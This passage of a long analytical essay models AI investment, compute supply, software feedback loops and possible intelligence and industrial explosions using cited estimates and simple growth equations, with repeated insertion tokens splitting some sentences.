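British investors put about 8% of the country's GDP into railways in 1847. AI investment in the United States is between 0.8% and 2% of GDP, depending on what the figure includes.

Juniewicz (2026) gives the lowest figure in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, an analysis for Epoch AI. She estimates that AI-related buildings, computers and networking made up about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Computing infrastructure as a whole came to about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% between 2015 and 2022. To separate AI from ordinary computer purchases, she counts only spending above the earlier trend.

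Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent about $150 billion on capital projects in the same quarter, or about 2% of US GDP. But these companies also build abroad, and not everything they build is for AI. Roeloffs (2026), in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*, reports that the research firm TS Lombard forecasts AI investment of about 2% of US GDP for the whole of 2026. TS Lombard expects AI to surpass the American railway boom of the late nineteenth century as the largest infrastructure project in US history. Britain's own railway boom, in the 1840s, took at least four times as large a share of national income as AI takes now.

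AI investment could therefore double twice before reaching the British share of 1847. If it doubled every year, it would reach that share in 2028, about when the borrowed chip capacity will probably have run out. Spending in one part of the supply chain has recently grown that fast. The four largest chip designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025.

Paying for data centers is getting harder. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the five cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings. But in an August study of Anthropic's expansion, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The railway boom ended when the new lines earned less than investors had hoped, and the data center boom could end the same way. Investors would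 then be left with less of lasting value than the railway investors were, because much of the track from the 1840s stayed in use for generations, whereas a server may need replacing after about five years.

### Permits and local opposition

Public opposition also delays some projects. Axios reports that many people blame data centers for rising electricity prices. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed temporarily halting permits for new data centers. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban. Sightline's analyst told Latitude Media that community resistance had become "a true material driver of attrition" among planned projects.

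Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in June that local opposition rarely affects hardware due soon. The Indiana counties that had passed moratoriums had no data centers, and Maine had less than 5 megawatts planned. Developers often withdraw a proposal before a vote and try somewhere with less opposition, sometimes on land they already own. Most blocked projects are at an early stage, so opposition will probably affect openings in 2028 and later more than those in 2027.

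Project Jupiter shows that local resistance can matter even when a project has Oracle's money behind it and is well past the announcement stage. State regulators received about 7,155 comments on its power plants and ordered a public hearing. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, opposition seldom kills a project of this size, but it can add months to each permit. Those delays accumulate when a project needs a pipeline, a power plant and a building to be ready together. If moratoriums spread, developers will also have fewer places to build.

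### Expected and unexpected demand

AI hardware seems to bring back the long build times of the industrial era. A large transformer takes longer to arrive than a steam engine took to build, and Chevron's turbines will take as long as the Liverpool and Manchester Railway did. Customers now have to wait for builders, whereas for most of the steam age, engine makers could have built far more than people wanted to buy.

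Long lead times have been compatible with fast growth because investors expected the demand and ordered early. A stock that doubles every eight or nine months grows about sixfold in two years, whereas Britain's steam power took more than 30 years to grow that much. Slow construction matters most when demand comes as a surprise, as it did with coding agents in early 2026.

A larger surprise in 2027 would be harder to absorb. If AI already used 86% of N3 capacity, outbidding every other customer would yield only about a sixth more AI chips on that process. Any further increase in wafers would have to wait for TSMC to expand.

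## Getting more AI work from hardware that already exists

TSMC's capacity limits how many new chips companies can buy, but the chips they already own can do more work when the software improves. If engineers halve the computing resources a task needs, the same chips can do twice as many tasks without a new factory, building or power line. In early 2025, DeepSeek's servers each handled about 400 conversations at once. Halving the resources each conversation needs would let each server handle about 800. Without that improvement, the additional 400 would require a second server and its share of a data center, which together cost about $425,000. The improvement is software, so a company can install it on ten thousand servers about as easily as on one.

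### Cheaper inference, cheaper training and greater capability

Algorithmic efficiency is how much AI capability or work a given amount of compute yields. It can rise in several ways, not all of which add AI workers. Reducing the compute needed for inference adds them directly, because the same hardware can then run more copies of the model.

More efficient training lets a developer reach a given level of ability with less compute. That frees chips for other uses, but running the finished model may take as much compute as before. For example, if better data lets a developer train the same model on half as many tokens, training takes half the compute, but running the model takes the same amount. If a model half the size works equally well, both training and running take half the compute.

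A more capable model can do tasks that earlier models couldn't, but it can also use more computation per task. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, looked at pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports the figures, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Reinforcement learning had taught the later models to do much more with about the same pretraining. They also reasoned at length before answering, so a company that moved its chips from GPT-4o to o3 got better answers but fewer of them.

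### How fast efficiency is rising

For inference, the most direct estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli (2026) uses in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate that the compute a model needs to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, falls about 3.2-fold a year after allowing for better hardware. At that rate, the same chips can do twice as much of this work every seven months. The installed stock of AI compute is also growing about 2.7-fold a year, and together the two would raise the world's capacity for work of a fixed standard almost ninefold a year. The 3.2-fold estimate is shaky because Gundlach and colleagues inferred it from the prices of a few open-weight models over a short period, and prices can also fall because sellers accept lower profits.

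*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI, the study combined models' scores on many tests with data on training compute, then separated the improvement due to compute from the improvement due to better software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range of twofold to fiftyfold across families of models, and central estimates of tenfold and twentyfold from two other methods in the same study. Its author's own best guess is about tenfold for all stages of training.

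The estimates vary so much partly because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A thousand eight-GPU servers could do that training in roughly three months. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

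Epoch AI (2026) attributes more of the progress to scale, estimating that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. But if outsiders have also overestimated other companies' recent training runs, the same gains in ability came from less compute, and estimates of software progress like Ho's are too low. Even the older estimates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) show software improving faster than compute grew. They put training efficiency gains at threefold a year and post-training improvements at another threefold (an informal guess by Anthropic), compared with 4.5-fold for compute.

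Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Compute can matter this much even when training runs are small, because researchers use most of their chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs in 2024.

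Steam engines improved far more slowly. After Watt's engine, the coal needed for each horsepower took more than a century to fall about sixfold, the same improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate for AI training in a single year. To get most of that gain, a mill owner also had to buy a new engine or at least a stronger boiler. Saving coal was worth less than saving compute, because an engine that burned half as much coal cut the fuel bill but didn't turn twice as many looms. Software that halves the compute per task halves both the equipment and the electricity needed, and equipment makes up about nine-tenths of the cost of running a model.

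### When software progress can sustain itself

AI systems already do some of the research that makes AI more efficient. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, found improvements that cut language model training time by 1%. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they can improve the software again, creating a software feedback loop. Whether this loop speeds up or dies down depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Researchers have already used some of the easiest ones, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

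Economists summarize this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling cumulative research means doing as much again as everyone has done so far, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. If r is 1, efficiency also doubles each time, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and every doubling takes equally long. More generally, each doubling of cumulative research takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first takes six months.

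| r | Time for the fifth doubling of research | Gain in efficiency after five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 months | 16-fold |
| 1 | 6 months | 32-fold |
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 64-fold |
| 2 | 11 days | about 1,000-fold |

Above 1, progress on fixed hardware keeps accelerating until some other limit stops it. Many people call this a software intelligence explosion. Below 1, the software still improves, but more and more slowly.

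Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli combined the inference estimate with three estimates for training and got an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates (in logarithms) is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. With the inference estimate alone, it would be 1.36. Other researchers' central estimates include 0.83 for chess programs, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1, with a lower end of 1.07.

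These estimates may be too high if past gains depended on larger training runs. Epoch AI's essay describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. A company that invented something similar during a software explosion would have no extra chips to achieve the larger gain. The essay argues that this makes an explosion less likely, though still possible. However, the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, and frontier models use tens of millions of times more. Much of the past progress may also have come from better training data, which might help just as much on fixed hardware.

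Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but expects its effect to be small. He thinks companies compare each model with its predecessor, whose training run was only slightly smaller. In his invented example, a new model appears 3.3 times as efficient as last year's methods, but is 2.5 times as efficient when retested at last year's scale. This correction cuts the growth rate by about a quarter. The same cut would lower Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 to about 0.8, below the threshold of 1. Tadepalli relies mainly on inference, where the bias may be smaller, but even a modest error could bring an estimate of 1.07 below the threshold.

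### Research labor and experiments

Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth also treats labor as the only input to research. Researchers need compute for experiments too, and a software explosion would multiply the researchers without adding chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs in a standard formula:

research effort = (a × compute^p + (1 − a) × labor^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

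In this formula, a is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula becomes compute^a × labor^(1 − a). The table starts with one unit of each input, weighted equally, and multiplies labor while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 2 times the labor | With 10 times | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
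| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a thousand times more researchers would not quite double research effort, and a million times more would barely raise it further. At an elasticity of 1, a thousand times more researchers would raise research effort about 32-fold. Progress might speed up by less than that, since researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work.

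A low elasticity would probably stop the software loop. If research effort has a ceiling, progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier by more than is needed to maintain the pace. If discoveries did that, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, and no such explosion has happened so far.

With more researchers, developers can design experiments more carefully, choose the most promising ones and try ideas on small models first. More efficient training also lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the frontier, more efficient training helps less, because developers use the saved compute to build better frontier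 models, and the experiments then have to use models close to those.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between compute and employees from 2014 to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year. If a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with a 2% rise in compute per employee, the elasticity is 2.

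Measuring compute in the ordinary way gave an elasticity of 2.58, at which a thousandfold increase in labor would raise research effort about 330-fold. Measuring compute by how many experiments of roughly frontier size it could run gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

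The results differ because compute became much cheaper while frontier models became much larger. Companies bought far more compute per employee as its price fell, which makes compute look easy to substitute for labor. But the cost of a single frontier-size experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, which makes it look like an input they can't do without.

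The data can't show which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption gives every company the same number of frontier-size experiments in every year, although the analysis was meant to show how companies varied that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in 2024 that implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, although the two sources may define the categories differently. Using the wrong ratio would not harm the analysis if the true ratio had never changed, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

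The staff figures also include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu advise caution about both results.

### Two models from 2026

Another weakness of the usual formula for r is its assumption that enough poor researchers can always replace a good one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work each chip does on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If AI only learns to do more kinds of task, a company has to spread the same chips over all of them.

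He measured capability by the length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. After attributing about half of the trend in task length to compute, he got a return of 3.45 on capability, well above the threshold of 1. The return on efficiency was only 1.07.

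Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and 49% ended in an explosion. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth ended in an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. His model leaves out compute for experiments, so 49% is too high if experiments are a serious constraint.

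Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI progress would sustain itself by speeding up AI research if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made that research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain since coding agents arrived at around 9% per point, three-fifths of that threshold. However, this estimate relies on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, and they think the gain has been rising.

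They also expect uneven progress, because AI will be better at some parts of the research than others. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by 90%, overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold, and even eliminating that step's compute would only double it. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that chips running one large model reach about 65% of their rated calculating speed, which leaves room for only about a 1.5-fold gain. A burst of progress from AI research could therefore stop once AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding.

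### How much of Anthropic's speedup came from AI

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80% figure.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI deserves credit for less than half of that acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute, which also speeds up the work. He models progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 1. Doubling the pace of progress then takes 3.5 times as much labor if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much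 if compute also doubles.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But if over half of the speedup came from adding chips, a company with a fixed number of chips couldn't count on repeating it.

### Experiments that could settle the elasticity

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, but it would cost less if AI agents supplied the extra labor. The company could spend even less by asking its research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

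Doubling the labor, however, would reveal little about the elasticity. At equal weights, it would raise research effort by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 41% if it is 1, and few companies could measure progress accurately enough to tell the difference. Ten times the labor would multiply effort by 1.8 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. Hiring that many people for a trial is impractical, but a company could run ten times as many agents if their chips weren't taken from experiments. OpenAI already makes changes on this scale, reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

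Companies would also need to repeat the trial as their models grow. If the elasticity falls with each repeat at the same experiment budget, experiments have to grow along with frontier models, as Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate assumes. Developers could publish some useful figures without any trial. Davidson wants them to report how well this year's methods work at last year's scale. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, a kind of data that Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to share.

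### Time lags in software, chip design and chip production

Even a strong software loop takes time to complete. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares it with two slower loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a new model, less for fine-tuning | about 50% |
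| Chip design | months to change the factories, then many months to make the new chips | about 65% |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | about 80% |

The percentages are Forethought's rough judgments, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The loop in which machines build more machines is the most likely to accelerate, because twice as many machines can produce about twice as much, but it is also the slowest to start. Adding researchers often helps less, because earlier researchers have already had the easy ideas.

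Training time limits how abrupt a software explosion could be. With an r of 2, the fifth doubling of research in the earlier example would take 11 days, but a company can't train a new frontier model that quickly. It would have to rely on fine-tuning and more efficient inference, or find faster ways to train.

In one of several outcomes Forethought considers plausible, software efficiency improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst, and then progress slows. Those ten doublings would expand the AI workforce as much as ten doublings of the chip stock, which would take about seven years at the current rate. Once software progress slows, any further acceleration would have to come from better chips and new factories, which involve longer delays.

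## How construction delays limit growth when machines build machines

Chip factories depend on other factories for machines and chemicals, and today all of them need workers. If AI and robots could do the work, the factories could use their output to build more factories, robots and chips without first finding people to run them. Such an economy's growth would depend on how much its machines produce and how long it takes to get each new machine running.

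### The delay equation

Economists use an AK model to describe an economy that never runs short of labor. Output each year is a fixed multiple, A, of the capital stock, K. If A is 0.8, machines worth $100 million produce another $80 million worth of machines in a year.

Suppose the economy reinvests everything, nothing wears out, and new capital starts work L years after someone pays for it. The capital that enters service now is then the output of L years ago:

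increase in K per year = A × (K as it was L years ago)

If K grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller L years ago by a factor of exp(−gL), where exp is the exponential function. Dividing both sides by K gives

g = A × exp(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because a delay has a larger effect when the economy grows faster. These rates compound continuously, so the doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by g. The table gives g for two levels of productivity.

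| Output per unit of capital (A) | No delay | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 a year | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 8 a year | 8.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

With an A of 0.8, the economy doubles in about 10 months if there is no delay, 17 months with a one-year delay and 22 months with a two-year delay. Making capital ten times as productive would make growth ten times as fast if new machines started working immediately. With a one-year delay, it raises growth only from 0.49 to about 1.6 per year.

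Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving who wrote *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses the same equation to show that productivity determines the growth rate when the construction delay is short compared with the doubling time. When the delay is at least as long as the doubling time, it limits growth, and extra productivity adds little. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) reaches a similar result for single technologies, whose growth depends on construction time when building takes much longer than earning back and reinvesting the cost.

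Construction times vary between projects. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of whether AI could make growth about ten times faster, uses a model with a typical delay instead of a fixed one. Delays have little effect in that model unless they are well over 18 months. The review considers delays of a few years most likely, and estimates that growth would be roughly 60% of what it would be without delays. The equation above gives almost the same answer, 57%, with the review's productivity of about two-thirds a year and a fixed delay of 18 months.

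Construction delays have little effect at industrial growth rates. If an economy grows by 2% a year and its capital takes five years to build, the capital entering service today was started when the economy was about 10% smaller, so the delay reduces the investment entering service by about a tenth. Britain's capital stock grew by 2.9% a year between 1830 and 1860. Even if every mill and workshop had taken four years to build, as long as a main railway line did, the reduction would have been about 11%. If an economy doubled every year (a continuous growth rate of 0.7), a delay of only one year would halve the investment entering service.

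The same equation shows how long delays would have to be to keep an automated economy's growth gradual. With an A of 0.8, new capital would have to wait about 62 years before starting work for the economy to double only every 15 years, as it does today. Even a five-year doubling time would require a delay of almost 13 years, and few factories or power plants take that long to build. If an economy could do without workers and reinvest everything, slow construction alone would not hold growth to industrial rates.

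Growth with construction delays might be uneven, however. *Endogenous growth and time-to-build* (Bambi, 2008) proved that an AK economy with a construction delay has a single steady growth path, which it approaches in waves. A survey of such models, *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), explains that irregular past investment makes today's capital stock irregular too. If investors build an unusual number of factories in one year, output jumps when the factories open, and reinvesting that output causes another jump later.

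### Hanson's labor from factories

Robin Hanson argues in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that factories have long been able to double physical capital, usually within a few weeks to a few months, while the number of workers has grown much more slowly. Extra machines are of little use without people to run them, so economies have had to grow mainly through innovation. If machines could replace almost all workers, he thinks the economy could plausibly double every month or so. His work on growth modes also suggested that the world economy might one day double every few weeks.

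Hanson gives no source for the doubling time of weeks or months. Such a figure could come from one robot's earnings. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labor at $30 an hour, earns back its price in six weeks. But it can't build another robot by itself in that time. It needs metal, motors, electricity and a building, and the industries that supply them also have to expand. An estimate that covers the whole supply chain will give a longer doubling time.

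Monthly doubling would also require very short construction delays. Without any delay, capital would have to produce about eight times its own value every year. With a three-month delay, this would rise to about 67 times, because the economy would have been one-eighth its current size when construction began on the capital now entering service. With a six-month delay, it would be more than 500 times.

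Hanson's formal model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* assumes that new capital is available immediately. With values he considered conservative, the economy grows 45% a year, doubling every 18 months. At that growth rate, a one-year construction delay would reduce the new capital coming into use at any time by over a third, so adding delays to the model would lengthen the doubling time.

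### Binder's input-output estimate

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on American industry to estimate how fast machines could multiply. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. According to Binder, Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was right to within a couple of percentage points.

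For *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder combined the 2017 tables for 398 sectors with figures on each sector's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out. He then looked for the mix of industries that would grow fastest if all output went back into production. In that mix, every sector grows at the same rate, because if steel grew more slowly than machinery, for example, machine makers would soon run out of steel.

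His main assumption is that robots and AI can do all the work, with production methods otherwise unchanged from 2017. If labor cost nothing and plants ran as they do now, the economy could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year. Paying for robots and computing power lowers this to 0.56. If plants ran around the clock except for maintenance, as they might in a war, the rate would be 0.79, and the economy would double every ten or eleven months. Machinery would make up 17% of output in such an economy instead of today's 1%, and construction almost 20% instead of 5%.

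Binder then added one delay for buildings and other structures and a different one for everything else. These are the growth rates for round-the-clock operation.

| Delay for equipment | No delay for structures | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| About 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
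| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

With an A of 0.79 and a six-month delay for all capital, the simple equation gives 0.59, close to the 0.58 from Binder's 398 sectors.

The delays in the table are average waits, which Binder estimates to be about half the construction time. If a factory takes a year to build, the first materials sit unused for a year, but the last ones go in just before it opens. A two-year delay therefore means the project takes about four years. Even with a two-year delay for every structure and a six-month delay for equipment, the economy would double every 18 months.

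Most factories now take one to two years to build, and chip factories take about three. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could build most structures in three to six months.

He also leaves the time orders spend in queues out of the delays. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* he later gives each sector its own delay, and counts three months for a power transformer even though customers wait years for one. This is reasonable for an economy that has been growing steadily, since an order waiting in line ties up little steel or copper and manufacturers would have expanded to meet demand. It is less reasonable at the start. Buyers wait for transformers today because manufacturers built too few transformer factories a few years ago, and a sudden change in what the economy needs would cause similar waits for many other goods.

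The effects of the other obstacles in Binder's estimate add up as follows. Each row includes the ones above it.

| Obstacle added | Around the clock, with maintenance | Every hour of the year, with no downtime |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labor) | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and compute | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 0.57 |

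In the middle column, average waits of six months for structures and one month for equipment reduce growth by about a sixth. Consumption then reduces it by almost half, so how much people save matters more in this estimate than how long they take to build.

Energy may be a bigger obstacle than the table suggests. Binder calculates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Before accounting for delays and consumption, an economy running on solar power with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45 a year, and one running on nuclear power at 0.50. A reader objected that four hours of storage is too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed in the comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

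### What machines could already do in 1947

Binder repeated the calculation with US tables and found that the maximum growth rate with free labor, meaning enough workers are available to run all the capital, more than halved between 1947 and 2017. The rate fell because American firms replaced workers with more and better machines, which raised output per worker but also tied up more capital for each ton of steel.

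This is good evidence for Hanson's view that people were the slow input, at least in the postwar United States. It is less relevant to Britain in 1800, when many manufacturers would have lost money on a steam engine even with plenty of workers.

The finding also suggests that an automated economy could grow faster by going back to older methods. A steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery is expensive when people earn high wages, but robots could make it cheap to run. Binder's central estimate of the growth rate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, after allowing for older methods, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and factories without offices or driver's cabs.

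That estimate is much less certain than the first one. For example, the limits on how cheaply firms could build each type of equipment are Claude's engineering guesses, not based on measurements. Delays also matter more at this speed. To grow at 1.5 a year with an average wait of six months, an economy would need capital productive enough to grow at about 3.2 a year with no wait.

### Getting from today's economy to robot factories

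All these figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States mostly produces services and consumer goods, and it has few robots or machines for making them. When Binder simulated the transition, total output took several years to double. Electricity generation doubled in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rose from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. He expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers at first, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheap.

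In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a longer process with three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots take over the physical work, and fully automated factories could double in number about once a year using existing physical technology. In the third, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

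Their estimate of annual doubling agrees with the one in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which cites it as support. But both estimates assume that AI can replace all labor, so their agreement is little evidence that it can. The first stage is easier to believe because it doesn't require manufacturing millions of robots first. AI could help people design factories and organize construction while most machinery was still of the kind that exists now.

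An economy could double every week only if new machines started work almost immediately. If they took a month to start, the machines entering service would come from the economy of a month earlier, when it was about one-twentieth the size. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that a machine shop making its own equipment would double in about a year, then reduced this to about five weeks by assuming, among other things, that everything was a fifth of the size. Many industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale, although the reader named ovens and electric motors as exceptions. Such a shop would have to build larger machines before it could make full-sized goods.

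### Records from South Korea and China

No country has come close to doubling its capital every year. South Korea's capital stock grew exceptionally fast, and FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for Republic of Korea* shows annual growth peaking at 17% in 1978. It slightly more than doubled between 1974 and 1980.

China's electricity production grew by between 13.5% and 15.5% in every year from 2003 to 2007, nearly doubling over the five years, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Elasticity Ratio of Energy Production*. Growth was slower over a longer period. Pew Research Center's *Electricity generation has grown much more quickly in Asia than elsewhere* reports that China generated 1,356 terawatt-hours in 2000 and 10,578 in 2025, a doubling about every eight and a half years.

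Korea's best year corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.16. Binder's estimate of 0.59, which includes delays but not consumption, is almost four times as high, and his estimate of 0.32, with consumption, is twice as high.

The start of Binder's transition is closer to what countries have already done. Doubling electricity generation in four years means growth of about 19% a year, only a few percentage points above China's best years. But the United States, which generated 4,520 terawatt-hours in 2025, would have to add an average of about 1,130 terawatt-hours a year, three times China's average annual increase since 2000. The next doubling, in two years, would require growth of about 41% a year, far above either country's record.

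Both countries needed workers and consumed much of what they produced, so their records don't set an upper limit on growth. With an A of 0.8, 30% of output reinvested and a one-year wait for new capital, the delay equation gives growth of 0.20 a year. Subtracting a few percentage points for wear leaves a rate close to Korea's best year. The match is only suggestive, because 0.8 comes from American industries in their fastest-growing mix. But it shows that a country can have machines capable of multiplying very quickly and still grow at 17% or less.

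*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an essay by an engineer who builds AI systems, makes a related point about solar panels. A panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, so A is about 1 for energy alone. If panels waited six months between manufacture and use, the maximum growth rate given by the delay equation would fall from 1.0 to 0.70 per year, which is still a doubling every year. Reaching that rate would require using all the electricity to make more panels.

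The essay also argues that much of the cost of complex equipment, such as MRI scanners, comes from skilled labor throughout the supply chain. If AI made that labor cheap, firms could afford to build such equipment faster than any country has so far. That is plausible for goods made in small numbers, but less so for steel or cement.

### Chips as a limit on automated industry

Every robot and AI worker needs computing power, and advanced chips are already in short supply, so chip production could limit growth. In the comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that doubling the production of leading-edge chips every year might be the main difficulty. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital such an economy needs, and that the economy could compensate for long lead times by expanding the chip industry.

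His reply works better for an economy that has been growing steadily for years. Doubling chipmaking capacity every year would require seven times the existing capacity to be under construction, but data centers account for only about 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so that economy could probably spare the resources. Today's economy would be limited at first by the supply of EUV machines. If ASML's capacity keeps growing by 30% a year, the rate it plans for 2027, it will take more than two and a half years to double.

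An input can be important even if it accounts for a small share of total cost. If robots can't work without chips, a chip shortage leaves them idle no matter how much steel and electricity the economy produces. Binder acknowledged that a chip shortage could be hidden inside one of his larger sectors.

Better hardware and software could reduce the problem. If computing capacity grew only 1.7-fold a year, as in the earlier example of a slowdown, and inference kept improving at the estimated 3.2-fold a year, the amount of AI work the chip industry could support would grow more than fivefold a year, which is more than enough for an economy that doubles annually. Another reader pointed out that manufacturers could also expand production of less advanced chips, which don't need EUV machines.

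The result is sensitive to how much computing power it takes to replace a worker. Binder assumes an amount similar to the human brain's. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he expects, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, not counting construction delays. He accepts that a requirement a thousand times higher could slow growth substantially, but expects falling inference costs to solve this fairly soon. If those costs fell 3.2-fold a year, a thousandfold reduction would take about six years. A chip shortage could therefore delay rapid industrial growth by several years, but is unlikely to hold growth down for decades unless software progress also slowed sharply.

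### Tasks that still need people

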